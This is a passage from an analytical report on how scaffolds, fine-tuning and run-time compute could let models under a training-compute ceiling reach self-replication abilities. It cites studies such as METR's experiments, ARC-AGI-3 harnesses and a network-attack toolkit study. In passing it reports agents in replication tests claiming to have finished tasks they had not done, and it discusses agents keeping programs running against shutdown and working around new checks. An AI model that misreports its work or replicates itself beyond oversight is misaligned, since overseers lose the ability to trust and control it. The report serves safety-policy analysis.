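| Toolformer | tools | over 20 on factual, maths and date questions; none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | prompting | over 26 on one language benchmark; about 2 on two others | none | 5–50× |
| Chain of thought (reasoning step by step) | prompting | about 9 on some maths and common-sense tests | none | up to 10× |
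| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | scaffolding | over 10 on short programming problems | none | about 80× |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | solution choice | over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | data | about 5 on general science; over 67 on hard maths | 10% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | data | about 10 across many tests | 2.5% | 1× |

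Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the survey, reports that some techniques improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while using under 1% of the original training compute. For a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, 1% is 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could easily fit most of these techniques under the limit even if the limit covered all training. But the 1% includes only the one-time computation. It excludes human labour, the cost of running the improved model and, when a model learns from a stronger one, the compute used for the stronger model.

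Davidson and colleagues called their work "non-experimental" because they ran no tests and took their scores from other people's papers introducing each technique. They had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought that the estimates were informative together. Some of the errors probably push in the same direction, though, so combining the estimates would not cancel them out. Researchers introducing a technique are likely to choose tests on which it does well, and to compare it with a much larger model only when the comparison is flattering. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain of thought with data from newer models, they found smaller gains.

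Developers also now apply many of these techniques themselves. They routinely train models to follow instructions and reason step by step, so someone who downloads a recent model cannot add that gain a second time.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

To measure improvement after training directly, METR (2024) assembled 195 tasks that its agents had not seen during development. It then compared the gains from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 with those from METR's own work on the agent around the model.

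To measure the effect of OpenAI's post-training, METR put three versions of GPT-4 into the same simple agent, which could run commands and Python code. The raw pretrained model completed about 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. METR then kept the June model and improved the agent. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, adjusted the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of about 6 points, and the increase was not statistically significant.

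OpenAI's training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, though OpenAI has published neither figure. This suggests that the gain from OpenAI's training was equivalent to very roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. If 26 points correspond to a factor of 10, METR's 8 points correspond to 10^(8/26), or about 2. Since the 8 points may be due to chance, the true factor could also be 1, which would mean no gain.

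METR said its estimates might be too high, partly because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which therefore probably did worse than it could have. For some groups of tasks, METR had also checked that an agent using a newer GPT-4 could do at least some of the tasks, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. The estimates might also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed a limited kind of training. Someone with the weights might have achieved much more.

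The tasks were also only loosely related to replication. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight. A few tasks were more relevant, such as repairing a broken server or keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down, but METR did not design the set to test dangerous abilities.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once somebody has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. That would be reassuring if the model's weights stay frozen, but less so if it can be trained further, because the larger increase came from changing the weights and METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

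### What the gains would do to a ceiling

Suppose that a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, and that people later find two techniques that help with the tasks involved in replication. One has a gain of 5 and the other a gain of 3. If the gains multiply, the improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with

10^24 × 5 × 3 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A ceiling ten times as high would have forbidden that second model. If the techniques overlap, perhaps because both mostly catch the same careless mistakes, the total will be lower. If the second adds nothing to the first, the total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 70B, which copied itself in half of the Fudan trials, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the overlap could determine whether a capped model reaches that level.

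The product of two techniques' separate gains is an upper limit on their combined gain, unless one technique makes the other more useful. For instance, fine-tuning can teach a model to use tools that the scaffold supplies. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the benefits of techniques more often overlap, but few studies had measured techniques both separately and together.

The studies they did find had mixed results. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, applied six techniques in succession to a billion-parameter model. Together they raised its success rate from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six slightly lowered it. In the study of cleaned science papers, the researchers also had the model answer each question many times and submit its most common answer. This increased the estimated gain from 5 to only 6 on school maths problems, but from 5 to 12 on a general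 science test.

### Where the measure breaks down

On a harder maths benchmark, the same two steps had estimated gains of 1,700 and 1,200,000. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures implausible. A huge gain may mean only that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test. Under the formula, a technique that adds 8 points has a gain of about 2.5 if tenfold training compute adds 20 points, but a gain of 10,000 if tenfold compute adds only 2.

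The gain from one technique can also vary between tasks. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples and ratings of good behavior, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, had an estimated gain of over 3,900 when people judged how well the model followed instructions, but none on many standard language tests. The first figure is too high because OpenAI had trained the model to please such judges. An average of gains like these would be of little use for a ceiling meant to prevent replication, because what matters there is the gain on the steps that capped models still fail. Nobody in the 2023 survey had measured that gain.

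How much a model improves after training also depends on how strong it already is. Chain of thought helped large models more than small ones, and the small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all, so a strict compute ceiling might keep models too weak to benefit. But in software-repair results collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on its scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. This may be partly because a model that already solves three quarters of the problems has less room to improve.

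Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a preregistered prediction that scaffolds matter less to stronger models. He ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require research and tool use. Of the three Claude models, the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most from a structured scaffold on the harder questions, and its score varied by as much as 28 points. So there seems to be no general rule about which models benefit most.

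Choosing a training-compute ceiling requires knowing a technique's gain at the ceiling itself, which may differ from its gain on larger models. A gain of 5 at 10^24 FLOP means that an improved model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches a plain one trained with 5 × 10^24. A ceiling of 2 × 10^23 FLOP would keep improved models at the level of a plain model trained with 10^24 only if the technique also has a gain of 5 at 2 × 10^23. If the gain is smaller at that scale, the ceiling could be higher, and if it is larger, the ceiling would have to be lower.

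Sometimes C′ does not exist. A bare language model can't browse the web or run a program, so no amount of training compute would let it rent a server, and the gain from its first scaffold is undefined. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for several agent scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent with another instead. Even where the curve reaches the required score, the world may not hold enough text for a training run that uses C′.

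*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) adds a theoretical reason why training may not reproduce everything a scaffold does. It compares models that answer after a short chain of reasoning with a scaffold that carries out a search, such as looking for a route through a network. The argument assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, which is widely believed but unproven. Roughly, this means that some problems solvable with very little memory can't be solved by any circuit with a fixed number of layers. If so, models limited to short reasoning can't match the scaffold on every problem, however much training they get. In the paper's experiments, models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of the same size performed worse than it did. Larger models and longer reasoning could narrow or close the gap, so there may still be a C′ for problems of ordinary size.

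### The elicitation gap

Compute-equivalent gain describes a technique that somebody has already tried, but a regulator also needs to know about techniques that nobody has tried on the model yet. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what it could do with better elicitation, meaning better scaffolds, prompts, run-time compute or fine-tuning. Nobody can measure the whole gap, because that would require the best possible elicitation. A better result shows only that the gap was at least as large as the improvement.

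Test results are therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If an agent completes a task without help or cheating, the model has the ability, but a failure may mean that the model lacks it or that the agent was unlucky or badly built. The man who got ordinary ChatGPT to count the dogs in ARC Evals' test image made this point in 2023.

With ten attempts, as in RepliBench, chance alone leaves a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate. An agent that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail all ten in about 5% of cases.

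More attempts would show how well that agent does, but not how well another agent might do with the same model. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o to repair 300 software faults. The best scaffold fixed 147 faults and the five together fixed 184, but only 52 were fixed by all five. An evaluator who used only the best scaffold would have recorded failures on 37 faults that GPT-4o could fix with another scaffold.

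*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which studies a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, found something similar with Claude Opus 4.5. Two scaffolds both scored 82.1% but disagreed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each solved six that the other failed, and together they solved all but one. Some of the disagreement in both studies may be due to chance, since a second run with the same scaffold would also solve a few new problems. This hardly matters for a safety test, because either way the model can do the task at least sometimes.

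A failure therefore deserves more weight if several teams tried hard with different scaffolds, fine-tuned the model for the task and allowed many attempts, and even the best attempts were far from succeeding. It deserves less if the agent completed most of the steps and then made a small mistake. Most of the small models' failures in Anthropic's replication test seem to be of this kind.

Davidson and colleagues recommended that evaluators use the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also proposed a safety buffer, which means acting before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time. The right buffer size depends on how large future gains will be, and the 2023 estimates are a poor guide to that.

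### Newer estimates

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported one of the controlled experiments that the 2023 survey lacked. He and his colleagues trained a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and measured how much compute three well-known improvements saved. Together, the three gave a compute gain of about 3.5 times. But all three were improvements to pretraining, and the team measured how well the model predicted text, not what it could do. The result shows that controlled measurement is possible on a small scale, but it does not change the estimates for scaffolds or fine-tuning.

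The closest thing to an update is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, also from 2025. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to think at length before answering. Epoch AI plotted the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute and fitted an S-shaped curve, which, unlike a straight line, can't pass 100%. It then found the compute at which the curve reached the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. On a set of difficult science questions, the gain from reasoning training was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9. Across three maths and science tests and several pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

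Epoch AI thought that reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute of these models. If so, the training behind this large improvement would fit under most ceilings, provided that the developer leaves some room. The improvement also came after METR's 2024 experiment, so METR's cautious conclusion looks too strong if applied to all later training. The comparison is imperfect, since METR tested agents and Epoch AI used exam-like questions with clear answers, where reasoning training works best. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

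The estimate also combines the effect of reasoning training with that of longer thinking, because reasoning models write much more before they answer. For Anthropic's Claude models, the two effects seemed about equal. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

For scaffolds, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is a more recent counterpart to the GPT-4 experiment. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference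 was significant. However, both products are meant for use with a person who checks in, and GPT-5 sometimes ended its work by addressing a nonexistent user.

This fits METR's 2024 result but not Starace's 28 points. The studies used different models, tasks and scaffolds. All of them compare agents that already have tools, so none measures how much a model gains from having a scaffold at all.

Other recent studies mainly find differences in cost. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that the amount of text processed per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that costs in some cases fell by a factor of about 100 at equal accuracy. Such savings could matter a great deal to an agent that has to cover its own expenses, even though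 they don't give the model a new ability.

METR has also begun to replace pass-or-fail results with a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. METR (2026) gives agents problems whose solutions people have already worked hard to optimise, scores the agents on a continuous scale, and plots the scores against the money spent. This method can detect smaller differences with fewer runs, and it shows whether an agent that failed on a small budget was still improving when the money ran out.

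None of these newer scaffold results can easily be converted into training compute. The conversion would require scores on the same tasks from several models in one family, and the compute used to train each model. When Epoch AI tried to extend its reasoning estimate to other developers, it had too few models for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, and no compute figures for Gemini. Llama's compute is public, but the family had no clear reasoning model to compare.

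## How much does the software around a model change what it can do?

Programmers can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon and share it with everyone who runs the same model, but estimates of how much a better scaffold helps vary widely. In 2024, METR's work on the scaffold around GPT-4 raised its score by 8 percentage points, which may have been luck. On one set of puzzle games, the same model has scored from 13% to 98% in different scaffolds.

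### One turn of the loop

Suppose someone asks an agent running on Llama 3.1 70B to keep a small company's website working for five days. On each turn, the scaffold assembles a text, the model reads it and writes a reply, and the scaffold acts on the reply. The model retains no information between turns, so any information it needs on day three must be in the text the scaffold gives it that day or stored somewhere it can look it up.

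The scaffold starts by gathering the current state, such as the time, the output of the last command and any new error messages. Otherwise the model would work from what it expected to happen. The scaffold also has to repeat the goal, because after several hundred turns the original request is far back in the context. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, built a control program that repeats the goal whenever the model stops before the task is over.

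Next the model plans, so that it doesn't just react to the latest error. Claude Code's instructions tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, but this can cause other failures. METR found a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked through a four-step plan, recognised at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A scaffold can reduce this risk by making the model reconsider the plan after a disappointing result. Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, uses multiple copies of the model to choose each action. One copy gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the top-rated action.

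The model calls a tool by writing a command, which the scaffold runs. Tools give the model abilities it lacks, such as fetching a web page, and they can also prevent serious mistakes. One METR task allowed only a limited number of queries, and in several runs Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the answers. A tool that saved every answer to a file would have prevented this.

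After the command, the scaffold should check the result against something other than the model's own account, for example by loading the website from outside. Some of the agents in AISI's replication tests reported finishing tasks on which they had done nothing. Checking matters far more on a long task than on a short one because there are more chances to go wrong. If the agent takes 500 steps and makes a fatal mistake on 2% of them, its chance of getting through all of them is

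0.98^500 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 24,000. If a check catches 19 of every 20 mistakes in time to undo them, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step and the chance becomes

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

Real mistakes are not independent or always fatal, and many are hard to detect. But the calculation shows how a scaffold could make a hopeless agent useful without making the model better at any single step. It also suggests that short tests may understate how much good checking helps on tasks that take several days.

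The model also keeps a file of notes that later turns will need, such as where the backup is or which repairs have failed. This should stop it from trying the same repair days later. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* categorizes 56 failures among agents trying to reproduce scientific results. In 14 of them, the agent ran out of time while making one unsuccessful fix after another.

Finally, the scaffold compresses the history. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the crudest way to stay within the limit is to drop the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that did this once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each turn adds 2,000 characters, the agent starts to lose its earliest observations after about 88 turns, probably well before the end of the first day. With the alternative,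 called compaction, the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. A summary can omit important details, so the notes also serve as a backup.

The loop also needs an outside monitor, because programs crash and freeze. Rodionov's agent has a supervisor that restarts it after a crash or a long silence, up to ten times per run, and normally resumes the saved conversation.

### One model on the same games

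ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it finishes and how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, runs every model in the same plain harness to make the comparison fair.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in this harness. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games almost tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

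Rodionov later ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games in an agent that let the model write and run its own programs. The agent was based on Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for programmers. He tested a general version, which he also used unchanged on other kinds of task, and a version with extra organisation and control designed for ARC-AGI-3.

| Scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
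| ARC Prize's plain harness | 13.3% |
| The same game interface with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general agent | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's agent for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

If OpenAI didn't change the weights in the meantime, the whole improvement came from software and the extra computation it required. The conditions are not perfectly comparable, since Rodionov set his own limit on the number of moves. Running code is also a large advantage in a puzzle game, and the people whose play set the human standard couldn't do it. But scaffolds normally include a tool for running code, so it belongs in the comparison.

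ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares two harnesses using a stronger model on non-public games. The standard harness now lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving hidden reasoning and compacting long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
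|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The most widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best result from each harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning switched off scored 34 points higher than the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting. Across the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. ARC Prize changed both memory features together, so we can't tell which helped more.

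Many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% in a different harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. In the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. The newer model therefore mattered more than the better scaffold in this comparison, but both effects were large.

Some of the improvement in these experiments comes from fixing a flawed harness. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they act and to keep that reasoning in the conversation, so a harness that discards it removes something they rely on. An operator can gain from fixing this mistake only once. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its whole input and can avoid the mistake from the start. However, an evaluator who tested a capped model in a poorly matched harness could badly underestimate it.

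### Programming and research tasks

METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex significantly outperformed METR's own scaffolds, which suggests that better scaffolding adds little once an agent has a sensible loop. The scaffold METR used for Claude Opus 4.5, ReAct, does little more than run an action, show the model the result and repeat, yet it did about as well as Claude Code, a commercial product on which Anthropic had spent a lot of effort.

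Claude Code might have needed a larger token budget, so METR raised it from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but the preliminary result barely changed. Earlier trials with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either. METR did not test the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a fairly large effect.

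*Life After Benchmark Saturation* shows that a scaffold that works well with one model can work much less well with another. GPT-5.4 completed 37 of 39 tasks in Codex but only 20 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for reproducing papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.6 completed all 39 in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code. Claude's three-task difference could easily be luck, and its two runs used different reasoning settings, but GPT-5.4's 17-task gap is much too large to dismiss.

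The scaffolds also failed in different ways. More than half of CORE-Agent's failures came from calculating the wrong quantity. OpenCode, another scaffold in the study, had no such failures, but its agents often ran out of time, gave up or failed to install the software the experiment needed. Someone who wanted to improve a capped model could look through such failures and fix the most common ones, provided that the model can use the fix.

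Some apparent scaffold effects come from flaws in the benchmark. According to the leaderboard page for the original *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. After researchers removed faulty tasks and shortcuts, Opus 4.5 completed 35 tasks in Claude Code and 32 in CORE-Agent.

### Equal accuracy at a hundredth of the price

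These studies each cover a few models. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison using data from a public leaderboard of AI agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) introduced the leaderboard with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The data included 18 models by the time of the 2026 analysis.

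In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that better algorithms make AI about ten times cheaper to run each year at a fixed level of performance, so such a switch could be worth two years of that progress. The effect was smaller in most cases. On a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, the specialist scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, which combines web searches with reasoning, it improved some models but made others less accurate, more expensive or both.

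The choice of scaffold even changed which models looked best. A model that beat another on GAIA in one scaffold had only about a 58% chance of beating it in the other. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, was among the models that lost the most ground in the specialist scaffold. It may be the closest to a capped model in that comparison, and its result shows that a scaffold tuned to a task won't necessarily suit cheaper models.

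The study also estimated whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences in performance. It began with an equation of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(price) + a constant for each benchmark

Here p is accuracy. The left side stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts for nearly five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Price and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variation. Adding a constant for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding one for each model.

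This analysis doesn't show that scaffolds generally matter more than models. The equation already includes price, which differs more than a hundredfold between models for the same amount of text, so price may account for some of what the models contribute. The models were also all leading or fairly strong ones, and the choice of model would have explained more if the data had included a much weaker one.

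Other comparisons suggest that the model matters more. Rodionov cites Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds on six benchmarks without tailoring the scaffolds to the tasks. Among closed models, the choice of model explained more of the overall variation than the choice of scaffold did. On the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, four Claude models using that scaffold scored between 42% and 78% on CORE-Bench Hard.

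Gundlach and colleagues point out that their results depend heavily on the baseline. They compared most scaffolds with one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model acts only by writing Python code. Many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against an agent with no tools. Specialist scaffolds may also fit their own benchmark so closely that they would do poorly elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of one customer-service scaffold because of leaked data.

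The data were not detailed enough to separate the effects of memory, tools, prompts and other components. They also don't track how scaffolds have changed over time, so they can't be used to estimate how much further a fixed model could improve in three years. Gundlach and colleagues thought there might be limited room to improve on today's designs, in which case gains would slow once everyone had adopted the best of them.

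### When the toolkit supplies the skill

A scaffold can also contain expertise that the model lacks. Anthropic's *Cyber Toolkits* summarises a 2025 study of multi-step network attacks by Singer and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. They tested six language models, none of them fine-tuned for hacking, on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. A toolkit translated the models' general instructions into specific commands.

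Without the toolkit, no model completed an attack on any of the networks. The best result was Claude 3.5 Sonnet taking a single file from one network. With it, models fully succeeded on five networks and partly succeeded on four others.

In this study, small models with the toolkit beat larger ones without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when neither had the toolkit. But all six models, including Haiku, had at least partial success with the toolkit in a simulation of the data breach at the credit agency Equifax, whereas Sonnet without it obtained only one file, from a different network. We can't convert the toolkit's benefit into a compute-equivalent gain, because nobody knows how much more training an unaided model would have needed.

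The conditions favoured the attackers. The networks had no active defences and contained only known flaws, and the researchers had written some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. Anthropic, which published the summary in June 2025, says real networks would require new tools. In effect, people did much of the hard technical work in advance and left the model to choose what to do next.

The same division of labour could help a capped model with the routine parts of replication. If programmers can turn a step into reliable code, the model no longer has to be good at that step, and everyone with a copy of the code benefits. It would help much less with adaptation, since programmers can write tools only for problems they have foreseen. If a website changes its layout or a provider introduces a new check, the model still has to find a way around the problem.

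### Do stronger models need less scaffold?

One view is that scaffolds will matter less as models improve, because strong models can devise procedures that programmers would otherwise write in advance. ARC Prize saw some of this when it gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code and the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols.

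Rodionov tested this idea by comparing his general agent with a version designed for ARC-AGI-3. The special version organised the record of play by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked, and took over some of the control. It gave the model no additional rules or solutions. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the general agent's score and 100% the special version closed.

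| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Special version | Points gained | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5% | 71.1% | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8.3 | 79% |

The scaffold added the fewest points to the strongest configuration's score but made up the largest share of the points that configuration had been missing. Both measures are reasonable, so part of the dispute is about which to use. The share seems more relevant to a long task, where an agent's survival depends on how many mistakes remain. GPT-5.6 Sol still benefited from the scaffold by either measure, which agrees with Starace's finding that the strongest of three Claude models gained the most from a structured scaffold.

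In one simple change, Rodionov made the control program restart a level after a loss instead of leaving this to the model. This alone closed between 34% and 60% of the remaining gap to the special version. The game's description already told the models to restart, but they did not always make good use of that information.

He also changed one instruction in the general agent, telling the model to stop and report when it was unsure instead of continuing until it had finished. No one answered the reports, and the control program only reminded the model of its goal and told it to carry on. Scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3 and in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. On practical command-line tasks, some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly. The instruction helped on games it wasn't designed for, but there is little sign that it would help an agent manage a server.

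The stronger model made better use of help in one respect. Rodionov let the agents practise on seven tutorial mazes before a harder one. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both effort levels. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores at xhigh effort and had mixed results at max. A scaffold that gives a weak model lots of past experience may therefore hurt its performance. Small models in Anthropic's replication tests also did not make effective use of the option to ask a larger model for help.

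The special version sometimes made up for a weaker model. With it, GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort scored 71.1%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol in the general agent at the same effort. GPT-5.5 used about four times as much computation as GPT-5.6 Sol, by Rodionov's measure, which weights the text that a model reads and writes. His experiment can't separate the benefit of better procedures from that of more run-time compute, and each comparison rests on only two or three rounds of games.

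Models and scaffolds may instead improve together. A company can train a model inside its own scaffold and then adjust the scaffold to the model's behavior, which outsiders can't easily do without the weights. Gundlach and colleagues think this is more likely than scaffolds becoming unnecessary. They cite the exceptionally strong results of Claude models in Claude Code, but acknowledge that their data don't show that joint development caused them. METR's results are evidence against a strong version of this view, since neither company's scaffold clearly outperformed METR's general ones, even with that company's own model.

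If stronger models need less help, scaffolds are partly a substitute for training, and capped models have the most to gain from them. Developers could watch how a strong model organises its work and write the same procedure into a scaffold for weaker ones. That would make a training-compute ceiling less effective, but only as far as the weaker models could follow the procedure. If the scaffold supplied everything useful that a stronger model would have devised, any remaining gap between the models would have another cause.

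If models and scaffolds improve together, how much scaffolding helps a capped model depends heavily on whether the ceiling applies to everyone. Llama 3.1 70B would probably gain little from scaffolds designed around much stronger models, and some might make it worse. Under an effective worldwide ceiling, however, developers would have no stronger new models to design for, so they would spend those years fitting scaffolds to capped models and training the models to work in them.

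The two views also differ on the danger of a leaked scaffold, such as the Claude Code software that leaked by accident in March 2026. A scaffold that suits only one company's model is of limited use to someone without that model's weights, but one that works well with any model could improve many open-weight models at once, with hardly any adaptation.

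## What does more computation at run time add?

Rodionov's experiments with puzzle games could not separate the benefit of a better scaffold from that of the extra computation it used. AISI has studied the effect of computation by keeping the scaffold fixed and raising the number of tokens an agent may use. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, no model finished with 10 million tokens, while the best model finished six of ten runs with 100 million.

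### Longer runs, more attempts and more agents

The simplest way to use more run-time compute is to let one agent work for longer. It can reason longer before each action, take more actions, and go back when it discovers a mistake. At about 2 operations per active parameter per token, a run of 100 million tokens on Llama 3.1 70B takes roughly 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Meta used about 450,000 times as much to train the model, so even a very long run uses very little compute compared with a training-compute ceiling.

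An operator can also start the same task several times from scratch and keep the best result, provided there is some way to tell which is best. A program that has to pass an automatic test is easy to judge, but for an essay or a business plan the operator needs another model, or a person, to choose. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mainly mathematical study, compares drawing more answers with training on more data. Drawing more answers is the better use of compute if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

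Several agents can instead divide a job. This mostly saves time. The total number of tokens stays about the same, or rises because the agents have to read each other's messages. Ten agents can look for ten sources of income at once, but they can't start a copy on a machine until one of them has obtained the machine. Agents can also check each other's work, though those running on the same weights are likely to miss the same errors.

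*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared one long run with ten independent runs, each a tenth as long. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, one run of 5 million tokens solved 42% of the tasks. For 61%, at least one of the ten shorter runs was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the figures were 67% and 70%, and the short runs did better only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. An agent repairing software has to read the code and try things out before it can make progress, so a short run often ends too early.

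The newest models gained the least from splitting the budget, and some did worse. An operator who can't recognise the right answer would gain less from the ten short runs than this comparison suggests.

### A chain of eight steps

Small errors compound along a chain of steps, as they may have done for the small models in Anthropic's replication test. If there are eight steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, its chance of completing them all is

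0.8^8 ≈ 0.17.

Now let the agent retry each failed step once. If it always notices a failure, and the retry has the same 80% chance as the first attempt, it fails a step only when both attempts fail. That happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the chance of completing the chain becomes

0.96^8 ≈ 0.72.

The agent makes only 1.2 attempts per step on average, so this large improvement requires at most about 20% more computation than eight steps without retries. An operator who instead restarted the whole chain after each failure would need seven attempts to have the same 72% chance of success.

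Both assumptions are optimistic. A retry may fail for the same reason as the first attempt, for instance because the model misunderstands how a program works. The agent may also miss a failed step and build the next one on it. The table shows what happens if each problem affects half of the failures.

| What happens after a failure | Success per step | Success on all eight |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 80% | 17% |
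| One retry; the agent notices every failure, and failures are independent | 96% | 72% |
| One retry; half of failures have a cause that also defeats the retry | 88% | 36% |
| One retry; the agent notices only half of its failures | 88% | 36% |
| One retry; both problems, independently of each other | 84% | 25% |

Further retries don't solve this. Enough retries would bring the chain's success rate close to 100% if failures were independent and the agent detected all of them. If half of the failures recur however often the agent tries, retries can't raise a step's success rate above 90%, or the chain's above 43%. If the agent instead misses half of its failures, the limit for the chain is about 39%.

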